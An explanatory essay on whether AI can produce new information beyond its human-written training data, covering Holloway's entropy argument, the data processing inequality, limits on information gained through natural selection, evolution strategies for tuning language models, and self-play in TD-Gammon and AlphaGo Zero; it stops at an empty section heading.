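# Whether AI can create new information or depends on human data

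## What information means, and the argument that AI cannot create it

Large language models are computer programs that learn to write by predicting text, and nearly all the text they first learn from was written by people. Researchers disagree about whether such programs can produce anything that this text did not already contain. The answer matters in practice because developers want other things to train on (games, simulations, the programs' own writing, scores from automatic checks, laboratory experiments), and each of these helps only if it contains something to learn. Eric Holloway, in *Can AI Create its Own Information?* (June 2023), argued that a theorem of information theory proves AI can never add to the information people gave it. Judging that claim requires some terms from machine learning and information theory, where "information" has two technical senses that are easy to confuse.

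### How a language model learns

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model works through a very large body of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and it can continue almost any text plausibly. To make it write, a program draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Text written this way therefore depends partly on chance, which matters for Holloway's proof.

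Developers usually go on to reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A language model might, for example, write a solution to a mathematics problem. The score can come from a verifier, meaning anything that checks an output without relying on the judgement of the model that made it, such as a proof checker, a suite of software tests or an experiment. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) describes the usual update, in which the training program subtracts a baseline from the verifier's reward, then makes answers that beat the baseline more probable and the rest less probable. This method requires a way to recognise good answers, but nobody has to write them.

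### Bits, entropy and mutual information

The standard measure of information comes from telephone and telegraph engineering. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon set aside the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineer, who has to build a system that works for any message the sender might choose. He based his measure on the number of messages the sender could choose from. If all are equally likely, the information in the choice is the base-2 logarithm of their number, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A teletype machine with 32 symbols can send five bits per symbol.

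When outcomes differ in probability, an outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. If a model gives a token a probability of one eighth, that token carries three bits for that model. Entropy, written H, is the average of this quantity over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. It is also the average number of bits needed to record each outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because most of its flips turn out as expected.

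Entropy is a strange thing to call information, as Warren Weaver warns in his introduction to *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*. If a sender chooses between two equally likely messages, the whole King James Bible and the word "Yes", the choice carries one bit of information, whichever is sent. Weaver adds that the measure applies to the whole situation, not to a single message. Noise on the line makes the received signal more varied and can raise its entropy, but Weaver calls the extra part "spurious" and subtracts it to find how much information got through.

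Mutual information, written I(A;B), is the average number of bits by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. Holloway, a senior fellow at the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, gives a good illustration in *Artificial intelligence is impossible* (2018), an article for the center's news site, Mind Matters. A traveller stands at a fork in the road and doesn't know which branch leads home. If the branches are equally likely, a reliable sign supplies one bit about the way home. If there is a one in ten chance that vandals have turned the sign round, it supplies about 0.53 bits. If the traveller flips a fair coin instead, the flip has one bit of entropy but zero mutual information with the way home.

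### Holloway's argument and the coin-flipper

Holloway's argument of June 2023 uses entropy. Call the human-written dataset D. Training is a mathematical function T that turns the dataset into a model, T(D). Generation is a function G that turns the model into new text, G(T(D)). Now for any function F and any random variable X, the entropy of F(X) is at most that of X: a function can send two different inputs to the same output, but it can't send one input to two outputs, so variety can only shrink. Applying this twice gives

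H(G(T(D))) ≤ H(T(D)) ≤ H(D).

Each round of training and generating can lose information but never gain it. Holloway concludes that AI will continue to depend on human authors, whatever the dataset or algorithm. He also concludes that AI will never reach the singularity, which he describes as the point where it takes over from human creativity.

The theorem is correct, but it applies only to deterministic functions, and T and G usually involve chance. Training typically starts from random parameters and takes the data in a random order, and generation draws tokens at random. If R stands for all these random draws, the output is a function of D and R together. Its entropy can be as high as H(D) + H(R), which has no fixed limit because a program can keep making random draws. A two-line program that prints random coin flips would eventually exceed the entropy of any finite dataset, so by the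 measure in Holloway's proof it creates information without limit.

This kind of creation is trivial, as Holloway himself has pointed out. In a 2018 Mind Matters article, he imagined paying for a lecture in which the lecturer only flips a coin and calls out the results, and for that reason he preferred mutual information to Shannon's measure. In *Does ChatGPT Pass the Creativity Test?* (Mind Matters, 2023), published a month after the entropy proof, he used a run of 100 coin flips as an example of something new that nobody would call creative. His inequality therefore fails for the systems he applied it to, but the reason it fails does not suggest that AI can create new knowledge.

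The bound also limits only total information, so it is very loose. Developers train large models on far more text than any one person has read, and a model could stay well under H(D) while writing sentences with information that is new to every reader.

### The data processing inequality

A better theorem was available, and Holloway had cited a relative of it in 2018, a law due to the mathematician Leonid Levin by which no mixture of random and deterministic processing can increase mutual information. The version in Shannon's terms is the data processing inequality:

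I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W).

Here W is the part of the world one wants to know about, such as the way home. X is the data in hand. Y is anything computed from X, such as a trained model, the text it writes, or a conclusion someone draws from that text. I(X;W) is the number of bits of information that X provides about W, and I(Y;W) is the number that Y provides. The theorem holds whenever Y depends on W only through X. The processing can use any number of coin flips, as long as they have nothing to do with W.

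Li and colleagues give a short proof, which runs as follows in these letters. The information that X and Y jointly supply about W can be split in two ways:

I(X;W) + I(Y;W | X) = I(Y;W) + I(X;W | Y),

where the bar means "given that one already knows". Since Y came from X and unrelated coin flips, someone who knows X learns nothing more about W from Y, and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative. So I(Y;W) is at most I(X;W).

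The road sign also shows how information differs from entropy. Suppose a walker copies the vandalised sign into a notebook and has a one in ten chance of drawing the arrow backwards. The notebook is then wrong 18 times in 100 and carries 0.32 bits of information about the way home, down from the sign's 0.53. Its entropy is the same as the sign's, because the arrow is still equally likely to point either way. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) notes that information appears whenever one message can lead to several, but that information *about* an earlier message cannot grow as later messages are derived from it.

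Holloway's argument becomes much stronger if it uses this theorem instead of the entropy bound. A model derived from D and the text the model generates cannot together carry more information about the world than D did, however clever the algorithm. But the conclusion that "AI never creates new information" follows only if nothing outside the dataset enters the process and the learner already has whatever its data imply.

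### A missing blood type and an unfactored number

Take a dataset that describes a hospital patient in every respect except whether she is Rhesus positive or negative, and suppose that what it contains about her parents leaves the two equally likely. One bit is missing. A program could compute over these records for a century and the odds would stay even. A single blood test settles the question. If a program orders the test and reads the result, S, then the data it works from are X and S together, and the ceiling rises:

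I(X,S;W) = I(X;W) + I(S;W | X).

The last term is the information the test gives someone who has already read all the records, which here is exactly one bit. The theorem still holds, but it applies to a larger set of inputs, and Holloway's T and G do not account for an input like the test. Li and colleagues use this term to determine when training on machine-made data can add information about the task, and they call a training process open if such a signal enters it and closed if none does. They also explain that chance can still be useful because random sampling produces varied candidates and the outside signal is used to select among them, though neither does much without the other.

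Holloway comes close to the same idea when he discusses a report that ChatGPT scored in the top 1 per cent for originality on a standard creativity test. He objects that the researchers submitted eight responses without disclosing how many they had generated, so people may have chosen the best. If they did, their choices were an outside signal. Picking one of 16 equally likely responses supplies four bits, whether a person or an instrument does the picking.

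A defender of Holloway can fairly reply that in the hospital the missing bit came from the blood, and that the machine created nothing. By the same reasoning, a nurse doing the machine's job would also have created nothing.

The other condition fails for a different reason. The number 8,633 is the product of two primes, 89 and 97, which a person can find by hand. If the primes have 300 digits each, a computer can still multiply them in a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method would let ordinary computers recover them from the product in any useful time. Yet the product completely determines its factors, so their entropy given the product is zero. By Shannon's measure, a machine that found them would add zero bits, even though the factors would let it read messages that the product was used to keep secret.

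Shannon's theory gives this answer because it takes no account of the cost of computing. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, treat the result as one of three apparent paradoxes: on the classical measures, deterministic processing cannot meaningfully increase information, and yet mathematicians derive new theorems from axioms, and the game-playing program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength from the rules alone. Their resolution is to limit the observer's computing power. Cryptographers already do so. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a random seed of, say, 200 bits into a much longer string. The entropy of the result is still at most 200 bits, but if the generator is secure, no observer with realistic computing time and without the seed can tell the string from pure noise. (Finzi and colleagues go on to propose a measure of their own,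 epiplexity, for the structure that such a limited learner can extract.)

Works with different aims agree on this point. In the framework of *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), reasoning adds nothing for a reasoner with unlimited computation, but it gives a finite reasoner access to information that was out of reach. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), whose full title includes the claim that self-improvement is "not near" without a different kind of method, also accepts that extra computation can improve access to the information in the inputs without exceeding the ceiling. Even Holloway's test of creativity requires a system to produce a new insight *efficiently*. This requirement concerns the resources a search uses, and his entropy inequality has no term for them.

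"New information" can therefore mean two things. Outside information consists of facts about the world, such as the patient's blood type, that someone or something must observe or measure because no computation on the data already held could supply them. Derived structure, such as the prime factors, a proof or a good chess strategy, already follows from the data or rules in hand but takes computation to reach. The data processing inequality implies that a sealed-off computer cannot produce outside information, but it does not limit how much derived structure the computer can work out.

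The line between computation and new information can be hard to draw. The melting point of a new compound may follow from known physics in principle, but the calculation is so long that melting a sample is the only sensible way to find out. Verifiers fall on both sides of the line. Li and colleagues count both proof checkers and experiments as external signals, but if the dataset contains the axioms and the rules of inference, a proof checker's verdict follows from the dataset, and strictly speaking I(S;W | X) is zero. The checker contributes reliable computation, while an experiment contributes information that was not in the dataset.

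Whether a result counts as new also depends on who already knew it. A program that works out a well-known chess opening from the rules has found something that is new to the program but that people already knew. A model might also find a pattern in millions of medical records that no doctor has noticed, which would be new to people even though their records already contained it. A proof of an open conjecture would be new to both people and the program. People who claim that AI "only recombines" or "truly discovers" often don't specify which kind of newness they mean.

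### Whether the argument covers people

The data processing inequality is not specific to machines. If a person's brain is a physical process that works on what she has inherited, seen, heard and read, perhaps with some randomness, then her writing can't carry more information about the world than those inputs did. So if the argument shows that machines can never add information, it shows the same of the people who wrote the dataset. People gain knowledge by observing the world and working out what follows from what they have seen, and a machine with instruments and computing time can do both, at least in principle.

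Holloway avoids this problem by denying that the mind is a computation. His 2018 article holds that minds can create mutual information, and gives the designer of the road sign as an example. The example is weak because the designer, or whoever drew her map, learned where the road went by travelling along it, and the sign passes that knowledge on. A program with a satellite receiver could label the fork equally well.

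His deeper claim concerns the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can decide, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. A halting oracle is a hypothetical entity that could. In Mind Matters' *Human intelligence as a halting oracle* (2018), Holloway defends Jonathan Bartlett's proposal to model the human mind as one. The obvious objection is that one can restate unsolved mathematical problems as halting questions, and people can't answer them all. Holloway replies that a mind might be a *partial* oracle, which can't answer every halting question but can answer an infinite set of them that no single program could. He says there is a formal proof that partial oracles break the law that computation cannot increase information.

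Even if that proof is sound, it shows only what a halting oracle could do, not that any person is one. People's success at spotting endless loops is poor evidence that they are oracles, because ordinary programs spot many of them too, and some program could produce any finite record of correct answers. A critic in *Eric Holloway: Wrap up Experiment on Mutual Information*, a thread on the Peaceful Science forum, wrote that Holloway's claims about information require people to be halting oracles, and that this is far from obvious. Another participant, in *Intelligence and Halting Oracles*, wrote that people demonstrably are not. The exemption for people therefore rests on a contested claim about the mind, which the inequality does not support.

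Holloway has since argued from experience. In the Mind Matters podcast *AI Language Models* (2025), he observes that writers get better by reading one another, whereas models that train repeatedly on their own output get worse, an effect known as model collapse. The effect is real under some conditions, but the comparison is uneven because the writers also have editors, readers and experiences beyond what they read, while the models have only their own text. A fairer comparison would be with a writer who had never read or experienced anything except her own drafts, and even she would have inherited her brain's basic design.

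## Evolution as a source of information, from the 1960s

Natural selection put information about the world into living things long before anyone could write. A cactus is evidence of a dry climate, as Peck and Waxman point out in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025), and a dry climate makes drought-resistant plants more likely. The plant's genome and its environment therefore have mutual information. Since 1961, biologists have tried to work out how quickly selection can build up such information, and their answers differ by a factor of thousands.

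### A narrow channel

Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes produce variants at random, regardless of what the environment requires. The environment then affects which variants leave offspring. An outside signal thus selects among candidates produced by chance, as in the open training processes described earlier.

Natural selection provides a very narrow signal. A gazelle may live ten years and survive droughts, parasites and hundreds of chases, but selection affects the next generation only through the number of offspring she leaves. If she dies because of a weak hind leg, her good eyesight disappears from the population along with the leg, and nothing records which trait caused her death.

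This limits how much information selection can supply per generation. Suppose that half of all newborns in a large population survive to breed. A type of animal can then at most double its share of the population each generation, which happens if all its members survive. A type that starts as one in 1,024 therefore needs at least ten generations to take over. Picking one type out of 1,024 equally common ones takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, so selection has supplied at most one bit per generation. If a fraction s survives, the limit is log₂(1/s) bits. Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents with 16 children, two of whom survive, which gives a limit of three bits.

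The bound assumes that genes alone determine which animals survive (accidents lower the rate), that the population is too large for luck to matter, and that offspring inherit their parents' type unchanged. It also measures only how much selection changes each type's share of the population. A full record of which animals lived and died would contain much more information. Specifying which 500 of 1,000 animals survived, for example, takes about 995 bits, nearly all of which the bound excludes as repetition.

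### Kimura, Worden and MacKay

The geneticist Motoo Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, measured genetic information by how unlikely it was to arise by chance. When a gene variant that starts at frequency p replaces its rivals, the gain is log₂(1/p) bits. During the replacement, carriers of the older variant leave fewer offspring, and Kimura showed that the rate of information gain is proportional to this loss of fitness. He derived a loss of 0.199 per generation from a theoretical principle. Dividing this by the natural logarithm of 2 gives about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that, at this rate, animals have accumulated around 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period.

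In *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022), Robert Worden restates a similar limit that he first published in 1995. If each mating pair has N offspring on average, the long-term gain is less than about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, which is one bit when N is four. Worden measures information in bodies and behaviour instead of DNA. For example, a species whose members all have blue eyes has one more bit than a species in which half have blue eyes and half have brown.

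He expects real rates to be far lower. In his example, a new sense organ requires 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20 per cent. A population is very unlikely to acquire all 40 bits at once, so he assumes the organ evolves in ten stages of four bits, each raising fitness by 2 per cent. Each stage takes about 130 generations to spread, so the rate is 0.03 bits per generation.

David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999. In his model, a genome has G sites, each in a good or a bad state, and an animal's fitness is its number of good sites. The population doubles each generation and the fitter half survives. With mutation as the only source of variety, the population gains up to about one bit per generation. With recombination, in which each child receives a mixture of two parents' genes, it gains on the order of √G bits. For a genome of 10⁸ bits, that is about 10,000 bits per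 generation.

The square root comes from the spread among individuals. Random genomes with G sites have G/2 good ones on average, with a standard deviation of √G/2. Removing the worse half of the population raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√G. With a million sites, the first cull adds about 400 good ones to the average. Without sex, the survivors' children would be near copies of their parents, and after a few culls little variety would be left to select from. Recombination puts the surviving genes into new combinations and restores much of the spread, so the next cull raises the average by about as much as the last.

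Part of the disagreement is that MacKay and Kimura measure information differently. The survivors of MacKay's first cull are the better half of the population, which counts as one bit on Kimura's measure, not 400. But the gap persists over time. A genome with every site in the good state has a probability of 2^(−G) of arising by chance, so it has G bits on Kimura's measure too, and a large enough population in MacKay's model approaches that state within some multiple of √G generations.

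The main disagreement is about whether the effects of genes add up. If each good site helps independently, one cull can improve thousands of sites at once. Worden calls this assumption absurd. He argues that a chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs every one of its enzymes, so fitness is more like a product than a sum, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. This objection is serious mainly when a factor is zero, because ranking animals by a product of positive numbers is the same as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms. MacKay had assumed only that small changes to an existing genome combine roughly linearly. Some evidence supports him, since genome-wide surveys show that many traits depend on large numbers of genes with small effects, as Hledík, Barton and Tkačik note in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022).

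Hledík and colleagues also proved a more general bound. They measure information by how much selection changes the probabilities of evolution's possible outcomes, compared with evolution without selection. In each generation, a population can gain at most its size multiplied by a measure of how much fitness varies within it, or twice that if selection acts on both parents. This can exceed the early limits by a factor as large as the population, but only when selection at each site is weak. Strong selection mostly affects how fast a variant spreads, which leaves no trace once the variant has taken over, whereas weak selection slightly changes the odds at many sites at once. In one of their simulations, 1,000 sites held only 0.088 bits each but together specified a trait with 88 bits of precision.

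Kimura's and Worden's limits therefore apply only under particular conditions. The new bound would in theory allow a gain of 600 million bits in a million generations, given an effective population of 10,000 and modest differences in fitness. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains.

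### What the size of the genome measures

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, so it takes at most two bits to record, and the whole genome takes at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. This is the genome's capacity, which, like a disk's, does not depend on how much useful information is stored. Much of the sequence is random with respect to selection.

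Peck and Waxman show that it is also unreliable to count only the sites where a change typically does harm. They put these at 7 per cent or more of the human genome, which would be about 49 megabytes, or the text of 80 English books. But in a standard model of evolution where every site can affect what every other site does, a random genome of five million sites acquires only about 17 beneficial mutations before any further single change would make it worse. All five million sites are then counted, giving ten million bits, although selection has altered only a handful of them.

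The count can also be too low. Hledík and colleagues point out that regions with no detectable selection could together hold a good deal of information if selection biases each site slightly. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of the 775 megabytes came from selection.

### Evolution inside computers

In a genetic algorithm, a program keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, discards the worst and recombines the rest with a few random changes. Andrews and Salzberg, in *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution*, generalised MacKay's model to help explain when such algorithms outperform methods that improve one candidate at a time. The cost here is the number of evaluations. A pass-or-fail test returns at most one bit, and a score with k possible values returns at most log₂ k. (FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two recent systems, use language models to propose the candidates.)

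Artificial-life researchers removed the explicit score. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, short programs copied themselves in a shared memory and competed for space and processor time. Ray wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions. Parasites of about 45 instructions soon evolved. They had lost their own copying code and ran their neighbours' instead. Hosts that resisted the parasites then evolved. Avida, a descendant of Tierra, gave programs extra running time for performing logical operations. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues reported that the hardest of these operations evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler ones also earned a reward, and in none of 50 when only the hardest earned one.

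New kinds of program became rarer as such runs went on. One likely reason is that there was little left to adapt to. Tierra rewarded fast copying, and once programs were short and efficient, they had few ways to improve. Avida rewarded a fixed list of operations chosen by the experimenters, and programs could master all of them. Parasites and hosts did give each other new things to adapt to, but only within a small world with fixed rules. Researchers still disagree about what unlimited novelty would require. Evolution in such a sealed world can produce surprising derived structure, but it adds no information from outside.

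### Evolution strategies and trained language models

Evolution strategies, which Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel pioneered, apply selection to lists of numbers such as the parameters θ of a neural network. A program makes N copies of the network, adds a small random perturbation εₙ to each, and scores them. It then moves the original towards the perturbations that scored well:

θ_new = θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zₙεₙ,

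where Zₙ measures how far copy n scored above or below average and α sets the size of the step. Ordinary training uses calculus to work out how each parameter separately affects the error. An evolution strategy gets one number for each copy, much as natural selection gets one number for each animal.

A single score can still reflect a lot of behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses the method to train models to judge their own knowledge. The score depends on how a model's answers compare with its separate statements about whether it knows them.

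Evolution strategies can tune large language models, although researchers long assumed that so little feedback could not guide a large model. Earlier projects used populations of 10,000 or more copies for networks with a few million parameters at most. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used 30 copies to tune every parameter of language models with up to eight billion. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. A Qwen model with seven billion parameters improved from 31.2 to 66.8 per cent correct, compared with 55.1 for the best reinforcement learning run. A three-billion-parameter version improved from 10.0 to 60.5 per cent, compared with 32.5. Evolution strategies did better on all seven models, even though Qiu and colleagues adjusted the reinforcement learning settings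 for each model and kept the evolution settings fixed. These results come from a single arithmetic puzzle, so they don't establish that the method is better in general.

They do show how little information can be enough. If each copy's score is the number of puzzles it answers correctly out of 200, the score carries at most 7.7 bits, and 30 copies return at most 230 bits per step. Even 500 steps would supply at most about 14 kilobytes to a model whose parameters take up 14 gigabytes.

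Almost all of the resulting movement is wasted. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) reports that the model moves 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each unit in a useful one. Geometry predicts a similar ratio of about √(7 × 10⁹ / 30), or 15,300, for 30 random directions among seven billion parameters. According to the paper, the irrelevant movement does little harm as long as it stays small enough, because the model's performance hardly changes in those directions.

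*Hyper-ES* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same geometry. It argues that irrelevant steps accumulate until the model drifts away from what it learned in pretraining, which makes the direct method ineffective and unstable. It proposes searching only among combinations of a few directions already known to reduce the error. Qiu and colleagues' results are evidence against the claim that the direct method is generally ineffective, but drift could still be a problem in longer runs or with larger steps.

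The type of score also matters. If two copies both fail every puzzle, comparing them gives no information. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses this to explain why earlier researchers had succeeded with a single pair of copies when scores were finely graded, while right-or-wrong scores seemed to need about 30.

Training a model from scratch is harder. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes a small language model that learned to predict text one character at a time using only evolution strategies. Large populations were critical, and a population of two did significantly worse on the same data. The comparison with Countdown is loose because the model and task both differ, but it fits the view that fine-tuning works with so few bits because most of the learning has already happened in pretraining.

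Worden gives a biological example of the same effect. Suppose a single gene has switched off eye growth in moles, but their DNA still contains the instructions for building an eye. Descendants that moved above ground could regain their eyes within a few generations, far faster than his speed limit seems to allow, because selection would have to supply only the few bits that turn the old instructions back on.

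### Small genomes and fast learners

The usual defense of evolution as a model for AI, despite its slow rate of information gain, is that it produced brains, which learn quickly. A human brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, so even a genome filled to capacity would have only one bit for every 16,000 of them. That is too little to list the connections, so the genome specifies how to grow a brain and how the brain should change with experience. The senses supply the rest of the information within one lifetime.

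Small changes to such instructions can have large effects. From his speed limit, Worden estimates that the design of any animal brain contains at most about ten million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, and that humans share about 99 per cent of theirs with other primates. He concludes that language must have been built mainly on existing abilities. These figures depend on the limit that MacKay disputed. But if they are roughly right, people differ from other primates by at most a few hundred thousand bits of brain design. All human writing was produced after those differences evolved.

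The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has compared pretraining with evolution, since both provide a starting point for faster learning. But evolution took many whole lives to gain each bit of information through selection, in an environment that already existed. Anyone repeating the process in a computer has to simulate both the lives and the environment.

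## Self-play without human games, 1992 to 2019

For a board game, the environment is a short list of rules, and a computer can play thousands of games an hour. The program can also play both sides, which researchers call self-play, so it always has an opponent. A program that starts from random moves and learns only through self-play uses no record of how people play, so it is a good test of whether a machine can gain knowledge without human data.

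### Backgammon with and without experts

Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, ran an early version of that test. His first backgammon network, Neurogammon, learned from recorded expert games and won a computer championship in 1989. For its successor, TD-Gammon, first shown publicly in 1992, he replaced the expert games with self-play. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a network that estimates each side's chance of winning from a given position. The program uses this network to score every legal move and plays the one with the best score. After each move, the training procedure shifts the previous estimate towards the new one, and at the end of the game it shifts the last estimate towards the actual result. The results gradually affect the estimates for earlier positions, until even opening positions get sensible estimates.

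The network began with random parameters, and its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. After 200,000 games, a small network given only the positions of the checkers played about as well as Neurogammon. The later versions that came close to the champions are weaker evidence, because Tesauro had added board features that he had designed by hand for Neurogammon. One of them lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

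TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For 30 years, nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls by "slotting", which leaves a checker exposed in the hope of gaining a valuable point. TD-Gammon instead moved one of the rearmost checkers. After this move did better in thousands of games simulated from each position, a few top players tried it and won. By 1995, slotting had virtually disappeared from tournaments.

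Tesauro thought the dice had helped, because they forced the program into a wide range of positions. He warned that in a game without dice, self-play might explore only a narrow part of the game and settle on a terrible strategy that happened to work against itself.

### AlphaGo and move 37

Go has no dice, and programmers took longer to write strong programs for it than for chess. Chess programs had become very strong with hand-written rules for judging positions, but according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, nobody found rules of this kind that worked for Go. The Google company DeepMind used neural networks instead. In March 2016, its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. DeepMind had first trained AlphaGo on thousands of expert games and then had it play against versions of itself.

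AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game astonished professionals. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, so the move carried 13.3 bits of information for a program that predicts human moves and assigns it that probability. Lee said the move convinced him that AlphaGo was creative. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that AlphaGo's search must have valued the move very highly to outweigh the low estimated probability of a person playing it.

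Move 37 therefore shows that AlphaGo could choose moves that the human players it learned from probably would not have made. But the move's improbability doesn't show that it was good, because experts almost never play most bad moves either. People can also find such improbable moves. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game had the same estimated probability of 1 in 10,000, and it helped him to his only win.

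The move also can't show that a program could have reached this level without human games, because AlphaGo had learned from them which moves to consider. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten earlier, overstates its independence when he writes on Google Arts & Culture that its decisions are "unencumbered by the tradition, theory, and teaching of human play". A sceptic could argue that AlphaGo had merely applied human skill more consistently than humans do. The essay *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, raises this objection and answers it with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's next program.

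### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero began in 2017 with random parameters and no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a loop in which a neural network and a search procedure improve each other.

Given a board position, the network outputs a probability p for every possible move and a value v, between −1 and 1, that predicts who will win, though both are meaningless at first.

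Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to a running average for every move on the way there. At each step, the simulation follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N_total / (1 + N).

Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the search has reached through this move, and P is the network's probability for it. N is the number of times the search has tried the move, N_total is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The second term starts high for moves with a high P and shrinks as the search tries them. A move with a low P can still get an occasional try, and if the results are good, its Q will be high enough that the search keeps trying it.

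The share of tries that each move receives becomes the search's own set of probabilities, π. The program picks a move according to π, then does the same for the other side, and so on until the game ends and the rules determine the winner, z, which is +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + k‖θ‖².

The first term pulls the predicted value towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third discourages very large parameters. The improved network then guides the next searches. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network replaced the current best only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against it.

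The loop depends on the search being better than the network that guides it. It usually is, because the network evaluates a position without looking ahead, while the search uses the rules to examine what could happen next. Late in a game, the search reaches finished positions, which the rules score exactly. Once the network can evaluate late positions, searches that start a little earlier can rely on those evaluations, so knowledge can spread backwards from the end of the game. The search still mattered after training, when the final network had an Elo rating of 5,185 with the search and 3,055 when it played its first choice without searching. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning three games in four.

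### More than one bit per game

A game's result supplies at most one bit of information. AlphaGo Zero's first training run had 4.9 million games, so their results supplied at most 0.6 megabytes to train a network with about 23 million parameters. But the network also learns from the search at every position.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60 per cent, move B 5 per cent and all other moves together 35 per cent. The search then makes 10 per cent of its tries on A, 80 per cent on B and 10 per cent on the rest. Recording moves drawn in the search's proportions would take about 2.8 bits more per move with a code designed for the network's probabilities than with one designed for the search's. Training adjusts the network to reduce this excess. A game of Go has a couple of hundred positions, so even much smaller corrections can add up to far more than one bit, although they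 don't add up in full because neighbouring positions are similar. Natural selection has no counterpart to this, because a gazelle's genes get no separate feedback on each of her escapes.

In self-play, the result of each game stays informative because the opponent is equally strong. A beginner who played only Lee Sedol would lose every time, so the results would carry zero bits of information. If one side wins 99 games in 100, each result carries only 0.08 bits on average. When the players are equal, each wins about half the time, so each result carries nearly one bit throughout training, from beginner to expert play.

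### What the matches established

Within months, AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish and Elmo, champion programs that relied on human-designed rules. Every program in the first column below learned without human games.

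| Program | Self-play games | Training time | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 3 days | Won 100–0 against the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | Won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
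| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | Won 60–40 against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

The 100–0 score does not isolate the effect of human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. In a separate comparison on identical data, two changes to the design each added about 600 Elo points. AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, is a closer comparison because it used the same learning algorithm and type of network but began its training with human games. However, Master also used hand-made features, so the difference between the two programs cannot be attributed to human games alone.

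In the cleanest comparison, one network was trained to imitate human games while another of the same design learned from self-play. The self-taught player was stronger within 24 hours. It was worse at predicting professionals' moves, getting 49 per cent right against 54, which suggests that it played differently as well as more accurately. Yet according to the paper's data tables, it predicted the *winners* of professional games with a smaller error. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh's conclusion that systems based on reinforcement learning can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise. The experiments firmly support the claim that human games were unnecessary. It is harder to tell from the experiments how much human games hold a program back, because a network that only imitates is bound to have trouble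 surpassing the players it learned from.

The chess result also needed a second look, because the first match allowed one minute per move and gave Stockfish only a gigabyte of memory for storing positions. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *AlphaZero* that the program won 155 games and lost six in a 1,000-game rematch with three hours per game. It also beat a version of Stockfish with a strong library of openings. In Go, the 2018 version of AlphaZero trained for 13 days and won 61 per cent of its games against AlphaGo Zero.

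### Where the knowledge came from

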